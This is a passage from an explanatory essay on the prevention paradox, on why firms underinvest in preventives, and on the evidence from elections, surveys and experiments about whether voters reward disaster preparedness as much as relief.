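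Others think that danger concentrated on one person matters in itself. In Norman Daniels's example, five tablets can either save Alice, who will otherwise die, or protect five people who each have a one-in-five chance of dying. Either choice prevents one expected death, and Daniels would save Alice. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler reply that one of the five will eventually be as badly off as Alice is now. Kelleher imagines two automated firing squads, one aimed at a single prisoner and the other set to shoot one of 1,000 prisoners at random, and sees no reason to stop the first before the second. Despite this disagreement, all of them would choose prevention when it saves more lives than treatment, and Daniels suggests that the concentration of risk may matter only in breaking ties.

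In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John takes the resistance to Rose's reasoning more seriously. John once heard a prominent epidemiologist praise Rose's strategy in a talk, then complain that the police had fined a friend for driving just over 80 on the motorway instead of going after reckless young drivers. By Rose's logic, the many drivers who speed a little may well cause more deaths than the reckless ones. John suggests that such reactions may reflect a real conflict between the duty to protect the people in most danger and the duty to improve the health of the whole population.

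*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) examines a theory that might reconcile these duties. Under ex-ante contractualism, a policy must be justifiable to each person, given the risks that person faced before anyone knew the outcome. John found that the theory fits common intuitions in many prevention cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

The comparison between dialysis and cholesterol drugs sets one person's interests against another's. Thompson (2016), in *Rose's Prevention Paradox*, argues that Rose's cases are different because the same people bear the burdens and get the benefits. Someone who wears a seat belt puts up with the discomfort and gets the protection. Thompson concludes that governments can sometimes be right not to adopt a preventive measure.

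If each person in Kelleher's population of 300 million values a one-in-ten-million reduction in the risk of death at $1, a measure that provides it is worth $300 million in total. At 50 cents per person, the measure is worthwhile for each person and for the country. At $2 per person, it costs everyone more than it is worth to them, so its total cost also exceeds its total value, even though it still saves 30 lives. A tiny benefit to each person is therefore no objection to a measure if the cost to each person is even smaller.

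The calculation is harder when people's risks differ. In the example town, eating less salt lowers a high-risk resident's chance of a heart attack by two percentage points and a low-risk resident's by a tenth of a point. The same diet could be worthwhile for one and not for the other, so a rule that applies to both trades one person's interests against another's. Pollution limits and vaccines that protect other people involve the same trade-off.

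### Why a treatment can earn more than a preventive

Differences in risk also matter to companies that develop medicines. Kremer and Snyder's *Preventives versus Treatments* (2015) shows that a company may earn less from preventing a disease than from treating it, even if its customers are rational and patient. In their simplest example, a disease does $100 of harm to anyone who catches it. One company can develop either a preventive or a treatment, and both would work perfectly and cost nothing to produce.

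If 100 people each have a 19 percent chance of catching the disease, each would pay up to $19 for the preventive, which would bring in $1,900. The treatment would also bring in $1,900, from an expected 19 patients paying $100 each.

If 90 of the people instead have a 10 percent chance of catching the disease and the other 10 are certain to catch it, the company still expects 19 patients and $1,900 from the treatment. But it can't tell who is at high risk, so it has to charge everyone the same price for the preventive. It can sell to 10 people at $100 or to all 100 at $10, and either way it earns $1,000. If the treatment costs slightly less than $1,900 to develop and the preventive slightly more than $1,000, the company will develop the treatment. The preventive would have been better for society because it removes the same harm for almost $900 less.

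The gap grows as the disease becomes rarer and the risk more uneven. Adding 900 people with a 1 percent risk and 9,000 with a 0.1 percent risk raises the expected revenue from the treatment to $3,700, but the preventive can still earn at most $1,000.

Kremer and Snyder used a model and data on risk in the US population to estimate that an HIV vaccine would earn its maker 26 percent as much as a treatment, or 38 percent after allowing for the lower incomes of people at high risk. For the much more common human papillomavirus, they estimate that a vaccine and a treatment would earn nearly the same. They also compared diseases and found that vaccine development was up to 40 percentage points less likely for those whose risk was probably concentrated in part of the population, such as sexually transmitted diseases. Drug development was no less likely for these diseases, so companies were not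 simply ignoring them, but vaccines against them might be harder to make for scientific reasons.

The bias can instead favor prevention when people don't learn how badly they will suffer until they fall ill. Suppose 100 people each have a 10 percent chance of catching a disease that does $100 of harm to one patient in ten and $10 to the rest. A company earns $100 from a treatment, whether it sells to the one severe case at $100 or to all ten patients at $10. It earns $190 from a preventive, because all 100 people face the same expected harm of $1.90 and it can charge each of them that amount.

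When insurers or governments buy preventives, the bias against these products is smaller. Some bias remains if the buyer negotiates the price after the company has paid for the research, which is a reason to agree on a price beforehand.

### Limits of the population strategy

Rose did not want doctors to stop treating people at high risk, and better prediction would make that approach more effective. *Telehealth and Precision Prevention* (2025) describes efforts to tailor prevention to people's biology, behavior and circumstances. In the example town, a better test might find 5,000 people in the moderate group whose true risk was 6 percent. Halving their risk as well would prevent another 150 heart attacks, for a total of 400, which is more than the population strategy would prevent.

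A small risk also does more harm when a whole population is exposed to it. Rose cited a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications occurred in only about one person in 1,000 each year. If everyone in the example town took a drug with that risk, it would kill about 1,000 people in ten years, three times the number of heart attacks that the population strategy prevents. Rose therefore asked for stronger proof of safety when a measure adds something, such as a drug or a vaccine, than when it removes something harmful, such as cigarette smoke.

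Prevention usually does not save money, though Fineberg notes that people expect it to. Kelleher explains that even a cheap measure is expensive when millions of people receive it, and that the people it saves live long enough to need care for other illnesses. Prevention may still add more years of life per dollar than treatment does, but a government that insists on a net saving will reject many worthwhile measures.

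Researchers also disagree about whether Rose's strategy would narrow the health gap between rich and poor. *Controlling the obesity pandemic* (2022) warns that measures aimed at behavior, such as persuading people to use less salt, would leave some of the inequality in place. High-risk programs have a similar weakness. Rose observed that the people who come forward for screening are often those who need it least. The effect on the gap probably depends more on how much effort a measure requires of people than on which strategy a government chooses.

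Suppose the risk of a heart attack is 3 percent for poorer residents and 1 percent for richer ones. A law that lowers the salt in all bread might cut both risks by a fifth, to 2.4 and 0.8 percent. The gap would shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.6, but poorer residents would still face three times the risk. An advice campaign might cut the risk by 10 percent among poorer residents and by 30 percent among richer ones, who have more time and money to act on the advice. The risks would then be 2.7 and 0.7 percent. The gap would still be 2 points, but poorer residents would face almost four times the risk.

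## Election returns after relief and preparedness spending

Rose thought that people have little motive to take part in prevention, and the formal models suggest that voters may not reward officials who provide it. Healy and Malhotra examined returns from more than 3,000 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 to see whether the president's party did better where the federal government had spent more on disasters.

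### How the study compared counties

US spending records list a program code and a county for each federal payment. Healy and Malhotra used the official program descriptions to sort disaster spending into relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and livestock, housing grants, and grants to local governments for clearing debris. Preparedness included the Army Corps of Engineers' flood-control works, beach protection, hazard mitigation grants, firefighter training, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. They counted disaster loans as neither. They also left a firefighting program out of their main estimates because most of its rapid growth after September 11, 2001, had to do with terrorism, but including it made little difference.

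From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 dollars. Disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year to property and crops. The imbalance in spending grew. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 1 cent, or 5 cents with the firefighting program included. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the shift was partly a response to criticism that focused on failures to help victims of the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

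To estimate the effect on votes, they related the president's party's share of each county's vote to relief, preparedness and damage over the three years before the election. The regression included a separate constant for each county and each election (fixed effects). These control for lasting differences between counties, such as a farming county's habit of voting Republican, and for anything that moved the whole country, such as a recession. The estimates therefore show whether a county that received unusually large sums swung toward the president's party more than other counties did in the same year.

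In the fullest version of the model, the result was:

vote share = 0.454 × ln(relief per person + 1) − 0.136 × ln(preparedness per person + 1) + other terms

The other terms include the damage, earlier preparedness spending and the party's vote in the previous election. Because the model uses logarithms, an extra dollar has more weight in it where the government has spent little.

### What the spending earned in votes

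Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increases the logarithm by 1.70, so the president's party gains 1.70 × 0.454, or about 0.77 percentage points. The same increase in preparedness spending is associated with a loss of about 0.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 0.1. The data therefore rule out a reward close to the one for relief, but are consistent with the small penalty that Gailmard and Patty's model of distrustful voters predicts.

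Healy and Malhotra estimate that one extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief spending. They calculate that 1 percent more relief over four years would cost about $122 million and win 4,500 votes out of 100 million. This estimate is for average spending, and the cost per vote depends heavily on how much relief a county already gets. In a county with 100,000 residents, of whom 36,000 vote, raising relief from $1 to $10 per person costs $900,000 and wins about 280 votes, or roughly $3,200 per vote. Raising it from $40 to $49 costs the same but wins only about 32 votes, or roughly $28,000 per vote.

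These figures may overstate how many votes relief wins, because presidents do not distribute it at random. For each additional percentage point the president's party had won in a county at the previous election, the county received 1.8 percent more relief. The regression controls for the previous vote, but it can't control for an administration sending money where it expects to gain votes at the next election. Preparedness spending did not favor counties that had supported the president's party, as one would expect if politicians think it wins no votes.

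### What a dollar of preparedness saved

Indifference to preparedness would cost voters little if preparedness did little good. To find out, Healy and Malhotra related the damage in each county to preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. They estimated that 1 percent more spending reduces damage by 0.105 percent, and turned this into dollars as follows:

- Damage averaged $47.0 billion in the three years before each of the last three elections, so a reduction of 0.105 percent is worth $49.4 million.
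- Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1 percent more costs $6.7 million.
- Dividing the first figure by the second gives $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar in a single cycle.

A levee keeps working after one four-year election cycle, but its later benefits are worth less. Healy and Malhotra assumed annual interest of 4 percent and annual depreciation of 6 percent, or 17 percent and 26 percent over four years. Each cycle's benefit is therefore worth the previous one's divided by 1.17 × 1.26, or about 1.47. If the first benefit arrives one cycle after the spending, the benefits are $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on, for a total of about $15. Relief spending had no detectable effect on later damage.

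The $15 figure is rough. The margin of error on the damage estimate alone allows anything from about $3 to $27. The calculation also applies the percentage reduction to damage in the whole country, although in nearly two thirds of cases a county had received no preparedness money before an election, so a 1 percent increase would have added no protection. This makes the estimate too high. But the calculation also leaves out any lives that preparedness saved, because it counts only damage to property and crops.

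The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project might return much less. Suppose a state has three possible flood projects that cost $10 million each and would prevent $250 million, $50 million and $12 million of damage. If the state builds the first two, it saves $15 for every dollar spent, but the third would save only $1.20.

Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that an extra dollar of preparedness spending might have returned less than the average dollar. They calculate that spending another $1 per person in the 2000 cycle, or $291 million in all, would have brought a net gain of about $4 billion at the average return, but only about $58 million if each dollar returned $1.20. The actual gain would have depended on how well officials had picked their projects. If they had chosen partly for reasons unrelated to safety, some of the best projects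 would still have been unfunded, and the next dollar could have returned nearly as much as the average one. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an electoral incentive one eighth as strong as the one for relief might have been enough to produce the extra spending.

### Why voters did not respond

The election data can test some of the five explanations for why voters reward relief and not preparedness. Delay does not seem to be the main one, since voters didn't reward even the projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, which received about 45 percent of preparedness money. Voters also didn't seem to credit the president in office when older defenses held, because incumbents lost no fewer votes over damage in counties that had spent heavily on preparedness in the past.

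Short memory also doesn't explain the results well. For both relief and preparedness, spending in the year before the election had about the same effect as spending over all three years. Healy and Malhotra use "myopic" to mean that voters are unwilling to pay before a disaster happens, not that they forget quickly.

Low visibility is harder to rule out as an explanation. Even the largest preparedness projects earned no votes, but most residents may not hear about a large flood-control grant to their county, and Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage. Malhotra wrote in Good Authority during the coronavirus pandemic that they had no direct evidence on why voters behave as they do, and that voters may not know about the spending.

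The most important test for interpreting the study separates payments to individuals from spending on shared projects. The table shows the estimated effect on the president's party of raising each kind of spending from $1 to $10 per person.

| Kind of spending | Change in vote share | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.9 points | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| Shared relief, such as clearing debris | −0.1 points | −0.6 to +0.4 |
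| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.2 points | −1.9 to +1.5 |
| Shared preparedness, such as levees | −0.2 points | −0.5 to +0.1 |

Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. A president got no more credit for clearing a county's debris than for building it a levee, even though the debris was visible and was cleared after the disaster. The study's main finding may therefore have more to do with private payments than with prevention. Most relief consists of direct payments, while nearly all preparedness spending goes to shared projects, so comparing total relief with total preparedness doesn't separate the effect of paying individuals from the effect of spending after a disaster rather than before it.

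Grants that help people protect their own homes would be a better test, because they are private and preventive. But only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the estimate of its effect on votes is compatible with a large penalty, no effect, or a reward bigger than the one for private relief. Healy and Malhotra warn against strong statements on this point, but they also write that voters appear not to value preparedness "under any circumstances", a claim the estimate is too imprecise to support.

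Some evidence suggests that preparedness can win votes when people take part in it. In the late 1990s, a FEMA program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and community leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favorable in participating counties than in others. However, FEMA selected the communities, and they may have been moving toward the Democrats for other reasons.

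### How much of the loss relief wins back

As in the earlier one-term example, the more lost support incumbents can regain through relief after a disaster, the less incentive they have to prevent one. In real elections, relief has restored between a small part of the lost support and more than all of it.

One of the largest electoral gains followed the flooding of the Elbe in August 2002, about a month before a German federal election that many expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats to lose. The government sent some 45,000 soldiers to the flooded areas and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund, and many victims had received money by election day. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude*, Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011) compared the 29 flooded electoral districts with the rest of the country. The Social Democrats gained about 4 percentage points in the flooded districts and lost about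 3 elsewhere, a difference of 7 points. The party's support had moved in parallel in the two groups between 1994 and 1998, and polls showed similar trends in the months before the flood.

The estimate combines the effects of the flood, the soldiers, the money and Schröder's conduct, so it does not isolate the effect of the payments. It does show that the party did much better than it would have if the river defenses had held and prevented the flood.

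Bechtel and Hainmueller followed the same districts through two more elections. About a quarter of the gain, or 2 points, remained in 2005. By 2009 they could no longer distinguish the gain from zero. They put the cost at a little over €60,000 per extra vote in 2002, or about €48,600 when they included the votes gained in 2005. They consider the duration an upper limit because the help was enormous, prominent and easy to attribute to the government. Few preventive measures have those advantages. Still, some voters can reward a government for something it did three years earlier, so forgetfulness alone is less likely to explain the lack of credit for prevention.

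American governors can also gain votes from disaster relief. To get federal disaster aid, a governor has to ask the president for a disaster declaration, which the president can grant or refuse. In *Make It Rain*, Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied how these decisions affected votes for governors and presidents from 1970 to 2006. A declaration in the six months before an election raised the governor's vote share in the affected county by about 4 percentage points and the president's by half a point.

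Presidents and governors both lost votes because of damage, but usually fewer than they gained from a disaster declaration. With $1 million of damage per 10,000 residents, Gasper and Reeves's estimates imply that the governor would lose about 1.8 points. A declaration would add 4 points, leaving the governor about 2 points ahead. Halving the damage through prevention would reduce the governor's loss by only 0.09 points. If prevention reduced the damage so far that nobody requested a declaration, the governor would avoid the loss but also miss the 4-point gain. Gasper and Reeves did not measure spending on prevention, but they suggest that both governors and presidents may have an incentive to underinvest in it.

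This arithmetic assumes that the declarations themselves caused the estimated effects. Governors who obtain declarations may also manage emergencies better, and voters may be rewarding that. Money cannot be the whole explanation, because when the president refused a request and no federal aid followed, the governor still gained about 2.7 points and the president lost about 0.9. Voters seem to reward a visible attempt to help as well as the help itself, so private payments are probably not the only reason relief is popular. Healy and Malhotra, who measured dollars over three years instead of declarations over six months, found that voters did not reward governors for federal relief.

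Incumbents in India win back much less of their lost vote through relief. Cole, Healy and Werker (2012), in *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments*, studied Indian state elections from 1977 to 1999, using monsoon rainfall to measure hardship. Rain one standard deviation above or below the best level for crops cut the value of farm output by about 5 percent and the ruling coalition's vote by 3.25 percentage points. Cole and colleagues estimate that a typical increase in relief won back about half a point, or roughly one seventh of the loss. They point out that punishing a government for bad weather can be rational, since voters cannot tell exactly how much of their hardship came from the weather rather than poor government.

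The amount of relief may explain part of the difference. The German fund covered about 78 percent of the direct damage from the Elbe flood, while Indian states spent an average of about 10 rupees per person a year on disaster relief (about 32 US cents at the study's exchange rate). If so, relief weakens the incentive for prevention most in countries that can afford generous relief.

An Indian state government therefore has good reason to protect farmers from drought, for example by building irrigation canals. But Cole and colleagues found that voters responded only to the last monsoon before an election and gave no credit for relief in earlier years. Elections are normally five years apart, so canals that saved the harvest every year would protect the government's vote in only one year out of five.

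Generous relief does not always help a government. The US government spent more than $94.8 billion on relief after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the president's party still lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that early coverage of the botched emergency response had already settled voters' opinion of the administration. A politician who neglects prevention and relies on relief therefore takes a risk, especially with disasters too large for emergency services to handle.

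### Why the studies disagree about disasters

*The political dynamics of voter retrospection and disaster responses* describes a literature divided over whether disasters hurt governments or help them. In the United States, for example, Healy and Malhotra found no clear effect of damage on the president's vote, whereas Gasper and Reeves found a small loss. The difference may come from timing, since Healy and Malhotra mainly counted damage over three years and Gasper and Reeves over six months. When Healy and Malhotra looked only at the last year, their estimate of the loss roughly doubled.

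Party loyalty also matters, and an average over all voters can hide large differences between Republican and Democratic areas. Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues argue in *Natural Disasters, 'Partisan Retrospection,' and U.S. Presidential Elections* that studies of only damage and relief have overlooked party loyalty. Jowei Chen's research on the 2004 Florida hurricanes, cited by Healy and Malhotra, found that relief won votes for President George W. Bush in Republican precincts, at about $7,000 per vote, but won none in Democratic ones.

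Voters may also not know whom to hold responsible. Gasper and Reeves describe Kevin Arceneaux and Robert Stein's study of a mayoral election held after severe flooding in a US city. Whether people blamed the mayor depended on how much they knew about politics and on their own experience of the flood. In an older study, Glenn Abney and Larry Hill found that in the 1965 New Orleans mayoral election, held soon after Hurricane Betsy, the mayor did no worse in flooded precincts than in dry ones. Some residents told interviewers that they did not know whether the mayor or the federal government was supposed to have built better levees, and others blamed the flood on God or bad luck.

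That confusion matters more for prevention than for relief. When a mayor rescues people from their rooftops, as the mayor of New Orleans did, residents know who helped. Several governments may share responsibility for a levee over several decades, so whether it holds or fails, residents have no obvious person to vote for or against.

Recent European studies suggest that disasters increase voters' demand for help more than their demand for action on the causes. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, on the German floods of 2021, reports that incumbents who promised reconstruction money benefited. Voters mainly wanted practical support and compensation, not climate policies. Bocconi's *Vaia and the Ballot Box* describes similar findings by Simone Cremaschi and Piero Stanig after Storm Vaia in Italy, where the Lega party gained votes despite its skepticism about climate change. These results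 reveal little about support for local defenses such as levees. Cutting emissions protects any one town only slightly and only if many countries do it, so a voter could reject climate policy and still want a higher flood wall.

### Prevention plans in French towns

Most of these studies measure damage or relief. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, tested prevention directly in French towns whose mayors sought reelection between 2008 and 2020. Mayors who expect to lose may decide not to run, which would make disasters look less harmful to incumbents than they are, so they corrected statistically for who chose to run. Natural disasters significantly reduced a mayor's chance of reelection. Prevention plans reduced the harm to town budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for these plans. Voters did reward investment spending and lower debt.

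The plans had real benefits for voters to notice. *Municipalities' budgetary response to natural disasters* (2022) found that towns spent more for about ten years after a disaster, and that prevention reduced the effect. Its sample included 22,972 French municipalities hit by disasters between 2000 and 2019.

The French result, which comes from a different level of government, may not confirm the American one, because a French prevention plan is a set of building rules, not a grant. Paul-Venturine (2024) explains in *Build at Your Own Risks* that the plans ban new construction in the most exposed zones and require protective measures in others. Someone who owns land in a no-building zone has an obvious grievance, while the neighbors may not notice that they are safer. If a plan wins a mayor 200 votes from people who feel protected and loses 200 from people who can no longer build, it will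 appear to have no effect, even though many voters cared about it.

Timing could also weaken any reward from voters. The authorities publish information about the hazard and introduce the building rules an average of six years later. French mayors serve six-year terms, so the mayor in office when a plan begins may have left by the time it takes full effect. Healy and Malhotra could check for this problem by looking at projects that finished within one term, but a plan that takes six years rarely allows such a check.

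The French study weakens one possible explanation of the American results, that voters reward only benefits they receive as individuals. French voters rewarded mayors for municipal investment, whose benefits are largely shared, like those of a levee. But a new school or sports hall is easy to see, so the study does not show whether voters object to prevention or fail to notice it.

### What a missing reward can mean

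Election returns show how people voted, but not what they knew or wanted. If a flood-control grant doesn't change the vote, residents may never have heard of it, may have credited someone else for it, or may have thought it a waste of money.

The method used in the American study would also miss some electoral rewards for preparedness. The constant for each election absorbs anything that affects the whole country equally, so if a president gained one point everywhere for a reputation for being well prepared, a comparison between counties would show no gain. The regressions also hold damage constant, so they leave out votes that an incumbent keeps because preparedness made a disaster milder. Such votes are probably few in US presidential elections, where damage reduces the incumbent's vote only slightly, but the Indian results suggest that there could be many elsewhere.

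Politicians may win no votes for preparedness spending partly because they expect none. An incumbent with that expectation has little reason to mention the spending in a campaign, so voters who would have approved never hear about it, and the next election seems to confirm the incumbent's belief. Past elections cannot show how those voters would respond if a candidate told them what the money had bought.

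## Surveys and experiments: what voters say when told about prevention

To learn how voters respond to prevention spending when they know about it, survey researchers describe the spending to people and ask their opinion. Most respondents favor prevention at least as much as relief, which is hard to reconcile with Healy and Malhotra's finding that US presidents gained votes only for relief.

### What Americans say they want

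In a study published in the *Journal of Politics* in April 2026, Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. A survey company recruited people to fill quotas for age, party and other traits, so neither sample was random, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the population. Before asking about prevention or relief, the researchers explained the difference between them.

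When respondents in 2021 had to choose, 69 percent put prevention first, 20 percent put relief first, and 11 percent wrote in a different answer. When they rated each kind of spending separately, with a reminder that spending much more might require higher taxes, 29 percent wanted much more spending on prevention and 22 percent wanted much more on relief. The forced choice makes opinion look more lopsided than it is, because people who value the two almost equally still have to pick one.

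Support was lowest among Republicans, Trump voters, people who distrust the federal government and people who see little need for experts. Even so, a clear majority of each group put prevention first.

The first survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have raised support. By 2023, support for spending more on prevention had fallen 6.6 points, about twice the fall for relief, but respondents still put prevention first by a wide margin. Older polls also suggest the pandemic did not create this support. In a 2006 poll that Gilens and colleagues cite, 70 percent of Americans called disaster preparedness a very important national priority, and 78 percent said the same of national defense.

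Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain opposition to preparedness, but Gilens and colleagues interpret that figure as a sign of mass support, because only about 3 percent of federal disaster spending from 1985 to 2010 went to preparedness.

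But the respondents did not know that, and someone with no opinion might well split a budget evenly. The median is good evidence that most people are not hostile to preparedness but weak evidence that they want a large increase.

Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, dealt with this problem by telling respondents how much their own state spent on relief and on prevention, along with the national average and the state's past losses. By Gilens and colleagues' account, the average respondent wanted about six times the current spending on both, which is different from wanting to move money from relief to prevention.

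### Whether experience or patience matters

Bechtel and Mannino found that being affected by disasters did not predict support for preparedness. They asked respondents how disasters had affected their households in the past ten years, and they matched each respondent's county to records of damage and injuries. The most affected third of respondents gave preparedness only 0.6 percentage points more of the budget than the least affected third, which is well within the margin of error. The county records are a rough measure, since many residents of a damaged county suffer no loss themselves, but the respondents' own reports gave the same result.

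The most patient respondents gave preparedness only about 2 points more of the budget than the least patient. The difference should have been much larger if voters neglected prevention mainly because they discount the future.

### Telling people what prevention achieves

Bechtel and Mannino also tested whether people underrate preparedness because they don't know how well it works. They told a random third of their respondents that, according to experts, more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. People who read nothing about policy gave preparedness an average of $44.4 million, and those given the experts' estimate gave it $5.25 million more. The information increased support among both Republicans and Democrats, but the people who received it still gave preparedness slightly less than half the money on average.

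*Prevention or relief?* (2026) reports on an experiment about an imaginary town at risk of flooding. American participants supported a relief policy no more than a prevention policy. When the town's residents were uncooperative, support for relief fell but support for prevention did not, so prevention had more support.

*Prevention or Relief?*, a poster by Kim, describes what appears to be an earlier version of the experiment. The 397 participants read that the governor wanted to raise $80 million in taxes, about $100 per taxpayer. Some read that the money would pay for a drainage canal before a flood, and others that it would restore the town afterward. The uncooperative residents vowed to defy any evacuation order. Participants may have felt that such residents deserved less help, a judgment that matters less for a canal that protects everyone.

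The wording also made prevention easy to support. Participants in the prevention group read that the river would flood that year and do at least $100 million in damage. They did not have to wonder whether the danger was real, whereas no real governor can promise that a flood will come or say for certain how much damage it will do.

### Voters who live with floods

Severe floods hit southern Malawi almost every wet season, so voters there have more experience of both disaster relief and preparedness than most Americans do. For *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (2023), Hartmann surveyed 810 people in 36 villages there in November 2018. Each respondent compared six pairs of hypothetical parliamentary candidates who had handled a recent flood differently, and chose one from each pair to vote for. Hartmann randomized the candidates' descriptions to estimate how much each feature changed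 a candidate's chance of being chosen.

| What the candidate did | Change in the chance of winning the vote |
|---|---|
| Put a lot of work into a preparedness plan | +5 points |
| Attended the meetings that coordinated relief | +9 points |
| Had a plan that limited the flood damage | +11 points |
| Donated money to the village | +12 points |
| Visited the disaster site and talked to victims | +16 points |

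Respondents gave candidates more credit for effort on relief than for effort on preparedness, but about as much credit for a plan that worked as for a donation. Hartmann concludes that voters value effective preparedness as much as effective relief but doubt that work on preparedness will succeed. As evidence, he notes that respondents who by chance saw more candidates whose hard work had produced a good plan gave more credit for that work.

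Hartmann inferred the pessimism from people's choices without asking what they expected, and had not registered the hypothesis in advance. Another problem is that every description stated whether the plan had limited the damage, so respondents had no need to guess this from the candidate's effort. They may have rewarded attendance at relief meetings because it suggested that the candidate cared about victims, which would also explain why they rewarded visiting the site most.

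The reward for a successful plan is easier to interpret. A preparedness plan protects a whole community and gives no one money, yet it won 11 points. Voters can therefore reward shared prevention when they know it worked. Here they knew because a flood had come and they had been told that the plan reduced the damage.

### Rewarding the politician

People may want prevention without voting for the politician who provides it. Gilens and colleagues asked their 2021 respondents to imagine a governor running for reelection in their state. Respondents rated four versions of the governor, who had or had not increased spending on prevention or on relief. A governor who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for the increase. The table shows the average answers on a scale from 0 (definitely would not vote for the governor) to 100 (definitely would).

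| Type of spending | Governor increased it | Governor did not | Gain from increasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 56.9 | 43.9 | 13.0 |
| Relief | 48.3 | 44.6 | 3.7 |

Gilens and colleagues estimated that the gain from prevention spending was 3.3 times the gain from relief spending, after controlling for whether respondents were told to imagine having voted for the governor before. The ratio is high partly because the gain from relief was so small. Prevention spending also raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

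Gailmard and Patty's model, in which voters punish incumbents for spending more on prevention, predicts the opposite result. Respondents were somewhat concerned about misuse of money. When Gilens and colleagues asked them to rate ten arguments for putting relief first, the argument that prevention spending is less visible and easier to corrupt scored 52 out of 100, slightly above the average. This concern did not turn them against a governor who spent more on prevention.

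Distrust can have a larger effect when people have a specific reason for it. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory experiment by Andrews, Delton and Kline in which thirty students, in groups of five, played for real money. Those playing citizens could pay to prevent a simulated disaster, but only a leader knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. When leaders profited from overpayment, citizens trusted them less and paid less for prevention. Andrews suggests committing the money to a specific plan in advance, and cites a small Oklahoma town whose mayor embezzled $4 million in prevention funds that had no detailed plan.

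An imaginary governor with no opponent also has an easier time winning voters' support than a real one. Trexler and Mullin (2024), in *Local News Reporting and Mass Attitudes on Infrastructure Investment*, gave 3,310 American adults a mock newspaper article about an election in a fictional city. The mayor opposed borrowing money to repair an aging dam or sewer system, and the only challenger supported it. The repairs would cost the average homeowner $40 a year in property tax.

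Some respondents read only a short item about the election. Others read a fuller report that the city had ignored repeated warnings from inspectors, or that similar infrastructure had recently failed, or both. About 60 percent of those who read the short item favored the challenger. The fuller reports raised that share by 7 to 9 points for the dam and 6 to 12 points for the sewers.

Reports of ignored warnings raised support for the challenger as much as reports of an actual failure. In the dam version, the failure had happened in a neighboring town. This suggests that voters can care about preventing a disaster without having seen one, as long as someone tells them about the danger. But the experiment tested whether voters would punish a mayor for neglect, and they may reward prevention less strongly.

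### What happened in referendums

Referendums are a useful check because the ballot itself describes the prevention measure to voters. Gilens and colleagues searched a national database for state measures from 1990 to 2022 that were specifically about preventing natural disasters, and found twelve. Legislatures had put eleven of these to voters at general elections. Nine of the eleven (82 percent) passed, compared with 75 percent of all 1,895 such proposals from 1990 to 2016.

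With only eleven measures, nine or more would pass about 45 percent of the time even if prevention measures had the same chance of passing as other proposals. Including the twelfth measure, which failed, lowers the pass rate to 75 percent. Gilens and colleagues also compared seven of the measures with other proposals on taxes, budgets or borrowing in the same states and elections. Of the seven, 71 percent passed, compared with 65 percent of the others, but one more defeat among the seven would have reversed the order.

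Some of the twelve are also doubtful examples of prevention. Louisiana's 2020 amendment, for example, let the state use its reserve fund for costs from federally declared disasters, which could mean relief rather than prevention. Most of the others are clearer cases. In 2006, 64 percent of California voters approved $4 billion in bonds for levees and other flood defenses, and in 2019, 78 percent of Texas voters approved about $800 million for flood projects.

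These results show that voters will often pay for prevention when asked directly, but not that they prefer it to other public works. They also provide little evidence about whether a politician would get credit. Legislatures tend to put measures on the ballot when they expect them to pass, sometimes soon after a disaster.

### How far to trust the answers

Survey respondents don't have to pay for the policies they support, so their answers may not reflect what they would actually pay for. In one question, Bechtel and Mannino described a proposed local dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million, and randomly varied its cost. Lowering the cost from $14 million to $2 million raised average support by less than 5 points on a 100-point scale. This small difference could be reasonable, since the dam was worth building at either price if a flood came, but taxpayers who expected to pay for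 it would probably have cared more about the cost.

Gilens and colleagues tested whether people would hold to their views after reading arguments for the other side. Half the sample read arguments for prevention and then rated their agreement with putting prevention first, averaging 80 on a scale where 50 is neutral. They then read arguments for relief, and their agreement with putting relief first averaged 55. The other half read the arguments in the opposite order, and their agreement averaged 61 for relief and then 72 for prevention.

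Prevention did better in both orders, which supports the conclusion that people prefer it. But both halves of the sample agreed, on average, with two contradictory statements. Some people may have changed their minds between questions, but many probably tended to agree with whatever a question proposed. The level of support measured by such questions is therefore less reliable than the comparison between prevention and relief.

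There is better evidence that people had thought about prevention before the survey mentioned it. Gilens and colleagues began by asking what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30 percent of respondents mentioned prevention while 33 percent mentioned relief. Those who mentioned prevention later expressed more support for it. However, the coding was generous, counting words such as "vaccine" and "climate change" as mentions of prevention.

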